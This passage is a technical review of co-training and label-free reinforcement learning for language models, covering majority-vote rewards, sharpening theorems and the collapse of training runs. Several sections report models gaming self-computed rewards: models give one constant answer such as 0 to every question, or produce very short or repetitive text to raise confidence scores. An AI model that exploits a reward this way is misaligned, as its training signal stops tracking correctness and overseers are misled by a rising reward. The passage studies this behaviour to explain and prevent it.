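Unlike Balcan and colleagues, Wei and colleagues allow confident mistakes. A small set of wrongly labelled inputs has many correctly labelled neighbours, so training the new classifier to give an input and its altered versions the same label spreads the correct label to the mistakes. The improvement comes from the alterations, because without this consistency training the new classifier can reproduce the old one's labels.

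It is hard to test whether real data expand, because the assumption concerns all possible inputs, and the images in a training set are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator, as a stand-in for the full range of images. They searched everything it could produce and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The closest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. This supports the assumption for generated images but does not measure $c$ for natural ones.

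Stronger alterations give each input more neighbours and so increase $c$, but alterations that are too strong make classes hard to tell apart. Rewording a maths problem is similar to altering a picture, though the theory covers sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes and so applies to reasoning only by analogy. The analogy still suggests when rewording should fail. If a model gets every version of the earlier price problem wrong, and rewording only produces other versions of it, the mistaken set has no correct neighbours, so training for consistency would preserve the mistake.

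### How errors leak from one view to the other

Balcan and colleagues also asked what happens when the views sometimes contradict each other. Their analysis here is a rough calculation, not a theorem. It follows three quantities:

- Coverage ($\text{cov}$) is the share of positive examples that the learners call positive.
- Opposite coverage ($\text{opp}$) is the share of negative examples that they wrongly call positive.
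- Purity is the share of the examples they call positive that really are.

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the links between the views connects a positive to a negative. From round $i$ to round $i+1$, the two kinds of coverage grow as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

$$\text{cov}_{i+1} = \text{cov}_i\,(1+\epsilon(1-\text{cov}_i)) + \eta\,(\text{opp}_{i+1}-\text{opp}_i)$$

$$\text{opp}_{i+1} = \text{opp}_i\,(1+\epsilon(1-\text{opp}_i)) + \eta\,(\text{cov}_{i+1}-\text{cov}_i)$$

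The first part of each equation is ordinary expansion, and the second is leakage from the other class. Once a few negative examples have leaked in, they bring in their own neighbours, just as the positive examples do.

At first this does little harm, because coverage grows exponentially while purity falls only slowly. But coverage can't exceed 100%, and the errors keep growing after it levels off. If half the examples are positive, overall accuracy peaks when $\text{cov}+\text{opp}=1$, for instance at 90% coverage and 10% opposite coverage. At that point coverage and opposite coverage are growing equally fast, and from then on the learners gain wrong examples faster than right ones.

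The table shows what the equations give if coverage starts at 0.1% and roughly doubles each round at first ($\epsilon = 1$):

| Share of links that cross classes ($\eta$) | Highest accuracy | Round in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 12 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 12 |

In all three cases accuracy falls back to about 50% within eight more rounds, because the learners end up labeling everything positive. With $\eta = 0.01$, purity is still 95% in round 9, when coverage is 40%, so a spot check then would find few errors.

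Balcan and colleagues ran simulations at the same three noise rates, on random graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view. As they expected, coverage rose quickly, accuracy on negative examples fell after a delay, and overall accuracy began to drop at roughly the predicted point. With less noise, overall accuracy peaked higher and later but still declined.

These learners do worse than they need to because they can't change a label once they have assigned it. A learner that re-evaluates its old labels in each round might let correct evidence outweigh the errors, as in the theory of altered copies. When labels are permanent, accuracy depends heavily on the number of rounds. A run that stops at the right time can be very accurate, even though it would eventually become useless if it continued.

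### How learners run out of disagreement

Even if errors do not spread out of control, co-training can stop improving because the learners have no useful labels left to exchange. In *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2007) studied two learners that each train on a few true labels plus pseudo-labels from the other. A pseudo-label can change a learner's prediction only where the two disagree, and it helps only if the other learner is right. So the learners need to disagree more often than the one providing the pseudo-labels is wrong.

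Wang and Zhou's 2017 analysis, mentioned earlier, gives a more exact condition. For yes/no questions, and if the learners pick examples at random, the proof guarantees an improvement in the first round only if the initial disagreement is greater than both

$$e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_2 \quad\text{and}\quad e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates. Two learners that are each wrong 20% of the time must disagree on more than 30% of examples. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32%, which is just enough. At error rates of 30%, they would need 45%, and independent errors give only 42%. Learners that fall short may still improve, but this proof no longer guarantees it.

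The argument doesn't depend on where the disagreement comes from. Two different algorithms trained on the same features can improve each other if their mistakes differ enough. This is encouraging for derived views, but the disagreement shrinks as the learners train each other. As pseudo-labels come to outnumber true labels, the second learner trains mostly on the first learner's predictions, and it fits them best by copying the first learner, mistakes included. Wang and Zhou prove that both the error rates and the disagreement converge, though not necessarily to zero.

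Their 2007 experiments show this on three data sets. The course data set contains Blum and Mitchell's web pages. The other two each have only one view, so two different algorithms used the same view.

| Data and number of true labels | Errors at start | Disagreement at start | Errors at end | Disagreement at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages, 12 | 15.1%, 17.9% | 15.7% | 11.9%, 12.7% | 14.5% |
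| Mushrooms, 6 | 17.3%, 16.8% | 6.0% | 13.0%, 13.4% | 2.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe, 20 | 43.2%, 43.3% | 19.7% | 42.4%, 42.4% | 8.4% |

Agreement was a misleading measure of progress on tic-tac-toe. Disagreement between the learners fell by more than half, while their error rates fell by less than one percentage point. At the end, each learner was wrong on 42% of positions, but they disagreed on only 8%, compared with about 49% if their errors had been independent.

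Co-training seems to help a classifier more when its partner disagrees with it more often. On the course page text with 12 labels, Wang and Zhou paired a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, with either a small neural network or naive Bayes. The two partners started with almost the same error rate, 13.9% for the network and 13.3% for naive Bayes, but the support vector machine disagreed with the network on only 1.8% of pages and with naive Bayes on 6.9%. The support vector machine's error fell from 13.7% to 12.3% with the network and to 9.7% with naive Bayes. With more labels, naive Bayes was also clearly more accurate than the network from the start, so those comparisons are weaker evidence about the effect of disagreement.

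Wang and Zhou also proposed a stopping rule that needs no labels. Training ends once the disagreement has changed by less than 0.001 over three consecutive rounds. On the course pages with 36 labels, this stopped training in round 49, with errors of 11.8% and 11.6%, compared with 11.4% and 11.8% after all 60 rounds. The rule avoids unnecessary rounds, but it doesn't indicate whether the learners are any good. On tic-tac-toe, it stopped training in round 39, with both error rates still around 42%.

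Running co-training longer can lower accuracy, as other researchers had seen in some language tasks when they ran it until nothing changed. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the learners coming to make the same mistakes, so that combining their predictions reinforces errors instead of cancelling them.

### When neither view contains enough information

Blum and Mitchell assumed that each view alone could determine the right label. Wang and Zhou (2013), in *Co-Training with Insufficient Views*, showed that co-training can still help without this assumption, as long as the two views give confident predictions on sufficiently different examples.

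Their later paper measures a view's insufficiency on a scale from 0, when the view always determines the answer to a yes/no question, to 1, when it never gives any information. The best possible classifier for a view has an error rate of exactly half the insufficiency. Suppose page text determines the answer for 80% of pages and leaves the rest at 50/50. The insufficiency is then 0.2, and no classifier that reads only the text can have an error rate below 10%, however many unlabelled pages we collect.

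Co-training can get each learner close to its own limit. The proof needs every unlabelled example to be clear to at least one view, and it needs confident labels to be right. The paper then relaxes the first requirement for views that still cover enough examples between them. If confident labels can be wrong, the guarantee is weaker. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the lowest possible error rates for the two views, and let $d$ be how often the two best classifiers disagree. With enough data, the error is then at most about

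$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2+d}{2}$$

If both limits are 10% and the best classifiers disagree on 12% of examples, this gives 16%, which is worse than either view's limit. The 16% corresponds to a worst case in which an example gets a wrong pseudo-label whenever either of the best classifiers would misclassify it.

This limit matters more for questions about facts the model never learned, which no rewording can supply, than for maths problems, where a faithful rewording still contains everything needed to find the answer.

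### Can we split one view into two?

Nigam and Ghani's experiments in 2000 led many people to split features at random when no natural split existed. But the evidence came mainly from text, where many words point to the same answer.

Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, tested co-training on 30 varied data sets, including medical records, credit applications and chess positions. They measured how close each split came to the two ideal conditions, sufficiency and independence. They assessed sufficiency by how accurately each view predicted the label, and independence by how much better than a default guess one view could predict the other's features, separately for each class.

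They then compared four ways of splitting the features, ranging from random assignment to a search over many splits for the one that best combined sufficiency and independence. They counted co-training as a win if it was significantly more accurate than training on the few labelled examples alone.

| How they chose the split | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 17 | 8 |
| Sharing out features by entropy | 6 | 21 | 3 |
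| One search, starting from the entropy split | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Best of 20 searches from random starts | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Best of 20 searches, using only the small labelled set | 8 | 17 | 5 |

Good splits helped co-training, which won on every random split where both measures were close to ideal, although all of those splits came from two of the 30 data sets. Giving independence more weight in the search made the views less sufficient, and giving sufficiency more weight made them less independent.

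The last row is the realistic one, because the first three searching and sorting methods used the labels of the whole data set to choose the split, and anyone with those labels wouldn't need co-training. When Du and colleagues used only the small labelled set, most of the advantage disappeared, and co-training did no better than an older method that needs only one view. Both had 8 wins, 17 ties and 5 losses.

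In 28 of the 30 data sets, the measured dependence was zero because the small samples had too few examples to reveal the connections between the views. Du and colleagues confirmed the problem on artificial data with 20 features and a known correct split. Their best search put 19 of the 20 features in the right view when it had 1,000 labelled examples. With 20 examples, it mixed the two views together, yet the measured dependence was again zero.

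Wang and Zhou (2010) suggested a different test, based on the chains of links described earlier. They split the words of the course pages at random ten times and kept the split that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. The pages formed 27 separate groups when their text was treated as a single view, 13 with a random split, and 9 with the chosen split. The chosen split was also more accurate than a random one in nearly every comparison. The test needs fewer labels than measuring independence, but they tried it on only one data set, with at least 10% of the pages labelled. It also doesn't check whether the links are correct.

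### NELL and the need for human corrections

NELL, the web-reading system mentioned earlier, ran something like co-training for years. It started in January 2010 with a list of categories and relations and a few examples of each. It used the example cities, for instance, to find phrases that tend to surround city names, then used those phrases to find more cities. It added the highest-confidence results to its knowledge base and repeated the process with the larger collection.

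Its developers knew that errors could compound, so they built in several protections. One component required a new item to occur with at least two trusted phrases, and it added no more than 100 items per category in each round. Some categories excluded each other, so an item labeled as a scientist could not also be labeled as a city. Other components used different evidence, such as the layout of web pages or the spelling of names.

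NELL still accumulated errors. In 2010 its developers reported that it had collected 242,453 beliefs in its first 67 days, about 74% of them correct. They estimated that 90% of the beliefs from the first third of the run were correct, 71% from the second third and 57% from the last. This looks like the fall in purity that Balcan and colleagues predicted, but some decline was likely anyway because the easiest facts tend to come first.

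In NELL, one error could lead to others. The system classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. It had processed text about people deleting their Internet cookies, so when it found text about people deleting files, it classified files as probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project and had co-invented co-training, called the result an "avalanche of mistakes".

For about the first six months, NELL ran without human help. It did well in most categories but was far less accurate in about a quarter of them. From June 2010, the researchers spent about five minutes every two weeks on each category and relation, correcting the obvious errors. This was very little labelling for a system with hundreds of thousands of beliefs, but it came from outside the system and corrected errors that NELL's sources of evidence had agreed on.

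## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A model that trains on its own majority vote lacks the several kinds of evidence and the human corrections that NELL had. Every vote comes from the same weights and the same question, so this is close to Blum and Mitchell's extreme case of two identical views. The majority vote can still be more accurate than a single attempt, but its advantage shrinks as training makes the attempts more alike.

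### How each vote strengthens the next

He and colleagues worked out what this feedback does to a single problem. They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, in which the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the reward $r$ stayed fixed and training ran until it could improve no further, the new probability of each rollout $y$ on question $x$ would be

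$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With the majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, the total probability $p$ of rollouts ending in the most common answer becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether the answer is right or wrong.

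Suppose $\beta$ is 1, which makes the factor about 2.72. The model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and assorted other wrong answers the rest of the time. With enough rollouts, the leading wrong answer wins every vote:

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
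| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The right answer starts only ten points behind and loses almost nine tenths of its probability in three rounds. Real training is slower because it makes only one small update between votes, so the table gives an upper limit on the change per round.

He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes during training and every update makes real progress in raising its probability. The final model produces only rollouts that lead to the initial majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. This result doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so accuracy on a problem ends at 100% if the model's initial vote was right and at 0% if it was wrong. They call this sharpening because training moves probability toward the answers the model already prefers.

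The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of training than its speed. The stated rate, at which the remaining probability $1-p$ is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, holds only if every update reaches its optimum. He et al. used no penalty term in their default runs. When they added one, they set $\beta$ to 0.005, for which the formula would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$ in a single round, far more than any training step does.

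*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier version of this result, a proposition that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely response to 1, which is harmful if that response is wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the same feedback as a race between a problem's leading answers. It lists attempts to keep a wrong answer from winning, such as filtering out ambiguous samples or replacing the majority-vote reward when the consensus is uncertain.

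Taking more votes does not help with a wrong leader. For questions with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* bounds the chance that a vote among $m$ rollouts differs from the answer the model really prefers. If the model gives the right answer with probability $\rho$, that chance is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$, the model prefers the wrong answer. A vote among 64 rollouts is right by luck at most 28% of the time, and a vote among 1,024 is right less than once in 700 million times. A larger vote measures the model's wrong preference more precisely, so it is less likely to be right.

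He and colleagues checked their assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On each problem, the leading answer began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts and had more than 98% after 50 steps. The same answer stayed in the lead throughout.

The next experiment measured correctness on 25 randomly chosen problems, again with separate training on each one. The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and the reward was its own confidence in each rollout. After 100 passes over each problem, the model's default answer, which it gives by always picking the most probable next word, had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model surer of its original answer. In the two successful cases, the rollout with the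 highest reward was usually correct from early on, even though the default answer was not. A confidence reward can therefore correct a mistake, but only if the model is already more confident in its better attempts.

### Early gains and later collapse

Sharpening should help a model that gives the correct answer more often than any other, and at first it does. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on majority votes among 32 rollouts with the same model trained on true answers. It uses three training sets and measures accuracy on competition problems that appear in none of them.

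On two of the training sets, the label-free runs reached about the same peak accuracy as runs trained with true answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems called DAPO, the two runs improved together at first. The label-free run then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and declined, while the run with true answers kept improving slowly. At its peak, the label-free run reached about 75% of the other run's final performance and roughly double the untrained model's accuracy.

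The decline coincided with a sudden jump in the self-computed reward. By that point the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on agreement, so a model that gives one fixed answer to everything earns the maximum. The model may learn to do this once it becomes easier than solving the remaining problems.

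*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. At step 846, the model answered one question about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength and another about the top speed of a wheel under friction. It worked out 68.4 grams of sugar for the first and the correct formula for the second, then gave 0 as the final answer to both. All its rollouts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward. The model could evidently still do the calculations, but its final answers no longer depended on them.

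A run is unlikely to recover from this state by itself. Under GRPO, a question gives no training signal when all its rollouts earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model away from its constant answer.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and again found that majority voting at first matched training on true answers, or even beat it. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update's batch and the penalty for moving away from the original model:

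- With 32 rollouts per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote gives a stronger and more consistent push toward the majority answer.
- When they split each batch into single-question updates, collapse came within 20 steps, because most of the updates used votes from an outdated version of the model.
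- The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training less steady.

He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings, and the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments support this for majority voting on a large fixed set of problems, but they can't rule out untried methods, and the models in all these studies are small. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a simple remedy, stopping training when performance peaks. But finding the peak with their method requires a small set of problems with known answers, so the procedure is no longer entirely label-free.

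The early gains also need to be interpreted with caution. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* points out that gains can come from spurious rewards, which have nothing to do with correctness, or from contamination, where the model's original training data included the test questions. Many of the experiments use Qwen models, and He and colleagues cite concerns about contamination as a reason to compare model families. A label-free run that matches a supervised one for a few hundred steps therefore doesn't show that its votes supplied as much information as the correct answers would have.

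### Confidence and entropy rewards

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement because they score each rollout separately, using the probabilities the model assigned while writing it. He and colleagues compared four of them with majority voting, tuning the settings for each:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
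| Majority vote | The same final answer as most other rollouts | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about the next word, on average | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Words that were probable, on average | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A probable response as a whole | Very short answers |

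The failures follow from the reward formulas. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a 20-word response gets a reward of 0.12 and a 200-word response gets less than a billionth. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over words removes this advantage for short responses but favors repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The model can then lower its average uncertainty by adding repetition to a doubtful solution.

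Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the training settings, but it produced smaller improvements.

He and colleagues argue that all five rewards sharpen the model, even though they fail in different ways. Under most of them, more probable responses earn more reward, so each update further favors the responses that were already most probable. They support this with a proof sketch, not a full theorem. The sketch leaves out self-certainty, which depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are rather than on whether it chose the most probable words.

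Before collapse, votes seem to be the better signal. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, compared several rewards on six mathematics benchmarks. Their average scores for two models were as follows:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 25.1 |
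| True answers | 38.3 | 30.1 |
| Majority vote | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Entropy | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Self-certainty | 34.8 | 27.0 |

The same paper gives an example in which the vote fails. The problem is to find the whole number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11,213,141 on division by 18. The right answer is 13, but most of the model's attempts gave 4, so the vote rewarded 4. The paper's method adds a reward for rarer answers when the attempts disagree. It scored 38.5 and 30.1 on the two models, only slightly better than plain voting.

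### Why training on more problems can make collapse more likely

He et al. found that training with majority voting became less reliable with more data, the opposite of what usually happens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 problems to 16,384, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable, but those with 512 or more consistently collapsed, ending with a rising reward and falling accuracy. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

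This may explain why majority voting has worked well in test-time reinforcement learning, where the model trains on the test questions themselves and there are usually few of them. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 questions of a mathematics competition, accuracy rose and then levelled off, but when they trained on about 17,000 DAPO problems, it rose and then fell.

The sharpening theorem can't explain this difference, or why a model would start answering 0 to everything, because it treats each problem separately and predicts that each will keep its initial majority answer. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces broader changes to its behaviour. As evidence, they report that the 512-problem run moved about twice as far from the original model as the 32-problem run.

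Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposed a more exact mechanism. In Ding's simplified model, there are $N$ yes/no problems, and the model's leaning on problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here $z_i$ is the logarithm of the odds of answering yes to problem $i$. $u_i$ applies only to that problem, while $v$ is shared by all the problems and $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain number or a habit of formatting answers in a certain way. Training can shift every answer at once by changing $v$.

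Let $p$ be the probability of yes on a problem. With a vote among three samples, training pushes that problem toward its current majority with an average force of

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The force is positive if the model leans toward yes and negative if it leans toward no. The leaning on each problem then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

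where $\eta$ is the step size and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average force over all problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening. It gets weaker as $N$ grows, because each problem receives a smaller share of the training. The second term comes from the shared direction, which every problem's updates move, so it does not weaken. In He and colleagues' runs, 600 steps covered each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest.

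If half the problems lean toward yes and half toward no, the forces cancel and the shared direction doesn't move. Random sampling soon disturbs this balance. Suppose the model starts with 62% probability on the more likely answer to every problem, and a chance nudge toward yes raises this to 64% on the yes problems and lowers it to 60% on the no problems. The force toward yes is now 0.065 and the force toward no is 0.048, so the shared direction moves further toward yes, which widens the gap again.

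Suppose the problems start at 90%, and the nudge produces 91% and 89%. The forces are 0.067 toward yes and 0.076 toward no, so training counteracts the nudge. Training switches from amplifying the nudge to damping it at about 79%.

So two processes compete. Sharpening gradually carries each problem past 79%, where it is safe, and the time this takes is proportional to $N$. Meanwhile the shared nudge grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With few problems, sharpening finishes first and the model keeps different answers to different problems. With many, the nudge becomes large enough to flip the problems on the other side, and the model ends up giving the same answer to all of them. Ding derives the number of problems at which the outcome changes:

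$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\, G}$$

The number $\delta$ is the size of the initial random nudge. $G$ measures how much the nudge can grow before the problems become safe, so $G$ is larger for an uncertain model and zero for one that starts above 79%.

In simulations, collapse typically set in once $\lambda^2 N G$ exceeded about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial confidence of 62%, $G$ is 0.51, which puts the critical $N$ near 510, compared with 536 in simulation. Doubling $\lambda$ would reduce the critical $N$ to roughly a quarter. Batch size makes little difference because it affects only the random nudge, and the critical $N$ depends on the nudge logarithmically.

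The 510 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but this doesn't confirm it, because nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a language model and another value would give a very different number.

Ding then tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of neural network that language models use. The network had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, it trained on its own majority votes. The ordinary network often ended up giving the same answer to every problem. This happened more often when Ding used more training problems or made the network's initial answers less certain.

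Ding also built a version without the shared direction. This version ran the network on the digits, ran it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any change that moves all outputs equally. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias at least as strong as a problem's influence on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse in this network. However, the remedy depends on the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer in this task, and most reasoning problems have no such symmetry.

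The theory was much less successful at predicting individual cases. Ding measured the couplings in each network before label-free training and used them to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network should have been safe under the theory because its $G$ was zero to three decimal places, but it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. One source of error is that the couplings change as the network learns. The measurements still ranked the runs by risk fairly well. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation for He and colleagues' result is still a hypothesis.

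Another of Ding's experiments shows that a model can collapse while still giving varied answers with high agreement. Ding added a bonus for keeping yes and no equally common across the batch. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed to a single answer. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs did, but their accuracy still fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. The networks had learned to sort the digits confidently into two equal groups by some rule unrelated to the sums. Ding attributes this to other shared directions, which move many answers together without favouring yes or no overall.

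Shared weights can also protect a model from collapse. If learning one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others, sharpening speeds up across the whole set. In Ding's simulations, this effect prevented collapse at every size tested when it was strong enough.

### Can a closed loop add information?

A more general objection applies even to a run that never collapses. The trained model is the product of the initial model, the questions and some random numbers. Nobody supplied any answers. By the data-processing inequality, which Dasgupta and colleagues used for their bound on two views, processing cannot create information about something it has no access to:

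$$I(\text{answers};\ \text{trained model}) \le I(\text{answers};\ \text{initial model and questions})$$

On this argument, label-free training can't teach a model anything, however cleverly it computes the reward.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the inequality but reply that it leaves out computation. A model may contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. A vote among 64 rollouts will then be right more than 99% of the time, but it takes 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. Training on the vote can teach the model to give that answer on the first attempt, so that it needs less computation to use information it already had.

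Their formal version uses a different source of hidden knowledge. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the original model. In their theorems, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$$

This score is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response with the highest score can be extremely hard because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. In the worst case the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently. Picking the most probable word at each step doesn't solve it, since a likely first word can lead to an unlikely response. A model can therefore give a response a high score without being able to produce it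 reliably.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to close this gap. One samples several responses to each question and trains the model to imitate the one with the highest self-reward. The other uses reinforcement learning to maximize the self-reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The imitation method works if the original model already gives good responses a reasonable probability, a condition called "coverage". A response with a probability of one in a thousand takes about a thousand samples to appear once. In the worst case, no method that samples a fixed number of responses per question can do substantially better. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses, however, can avoid the need for coverage.

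They also tested the idea on seven models and six tasks. Even before training, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses was often more accurate than picking the most probable word at each step. In some of these cases they then trained the model on its selected responses, and it kept much of the benefit when it gave only one response. On mathematics problems, one model's correct responses were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones, which is why selecting by probability helped.

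The theory covers a safer procedure than majority-vote training, because its self-reward comes from the original model and stays fixed. A model that started answering 0 to every question would usually lose reward, since the original model would assign most of those answers low probability. Majority-vote training recomputes the reward from the current model at every step, so a constant answer earns full reward as soon as the model gives it consistently.

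Even on this reply, the loop adds no outside information; the reply explains only how a model can make better use of what it has. It also depends on the assumption that the responses a model rates highly tend to be good, which has to be checked for each kind of problem. For example, if a model treats a 10% cut and a 10% rise as cancelling out, sharpening makes it give the wrong price faster and more consistently.

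How restrictive the inequality is depends on the type of question. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the question, so someone with unlimited time could work it out without further information. A model lacks an efficient way to find the answer, but the inequality does not limit how efficient its search can become. The practical limit in mathematics is therefore how well the model's own preferences separate right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, no amount of voting will reveal the result of an unpublished experiment if neither the question nor the model's earlier training determines it.

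That limit can be higher than the model's initial votes suggest. He et al. trained two models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 using majority votes. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 rollouts was right on about 51% of the questions for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 37% for a smaller version. If the models had settled on their initial majority answer to every question, as the sharpening theorem predicts, they would have ended near those figures. Instead, their average accuracy on single attempts was 68% and 49%. For the larger model, the difference is about five extra questions.

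The theorem's assumptions evidently did not hold when the model trained on all 30 questions together. Probability must have moved toward the right answer on some questions where the initial vote was wrong. This probably happened because the model uses the same weights for every question, so practice on one can improve its reasoning on another. He and colleagues also saw gains on problems outside the training set. The size of the effect is uncertain. Zuo and colleagues had reported only 40.2% for the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions, so the result depends heavily on the training setup.

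## Second views made from the same model

A derived view changes the wording, the weights or the task, and it can expose a mistake only if the change affects whatever caused the mistake. Two invented problems illustrate this.

A shop reduces a $90 coat to $20. How much does a customer save? The right answer is $70, but a model that slips on one word, reading "to" as "by", will answer $20.

A model with a misconception will probably make the same mistake however we word the question. For example, the slope of $x^4 - 4x^3$ is $4x^2(x-3)$, which is zero at $x=0$ and $x=3$. By Fermat's theorem, a smooth function has zero slope at every local maximum or minimum. A model might wrongly believe the converse, that zero slope always means a maximum or minimum, and answer that the function has two. It has only one, the minimum at $x=3$, because the curve flattens at $x=0$ and then keeps falling.

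### Rewording the question

In the variant of Co-rewarding that rewords questions, the model answers the original question and the reworded one eight times each, and the majority answer to each is used as the pseudo-label for the other.

We could reword the coat problem as "A coat used to cost $90 and now costs $20. How much has the price dropped?", which removes the "to" that could be misread. Suppose all eight attempts at this version give $70, while six attempts at the original give $20 and two give $70. The answers to the reworded version now make $70 the pseudo-label for the original, so training makes the original's two correct attempts more likely. The answers to the original make $20 the pseudo-label for the reworded version, but none of the reworded version's attempts match it, so they all earn zero reward and produce no training signal.

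This worked because the model was unanimous on the version it got right. If all eight attempts at the original had given $20, and the reworded version had produced six answers of $70 and two of $20, training would have pushed the model's answers to the reworded version toward the wrong answer, $20. Rewording therefore helps most when a model is more consistent on the wordings it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

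Rewording does not help with the other problem. We could describe the curve as the height of a path and ask how many hilltops and valley bottoms a walker passes, but a model that believes the converse of Fermat's theorem would answer 2 again. Its answers to both versions would earn full reward because they agree, as would those of a model that answers 0 to everything.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the one in training, to reword the questions, and told it to change the real-world setting as well as the wording. A much larger model may not be necessary, since the trained model scored 92.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with rewordings from Qwen3-8B and 93.7% with those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-1.7B was too weak and produced usable rewordings for only 27% of the questions.

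The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on 7,500 competition problems. AMC is another school mathematics competition. The last row is the slow-copy version, discussed below.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote, original questions | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
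| Majority vote, original and reworded questions | 80.2 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.6 |
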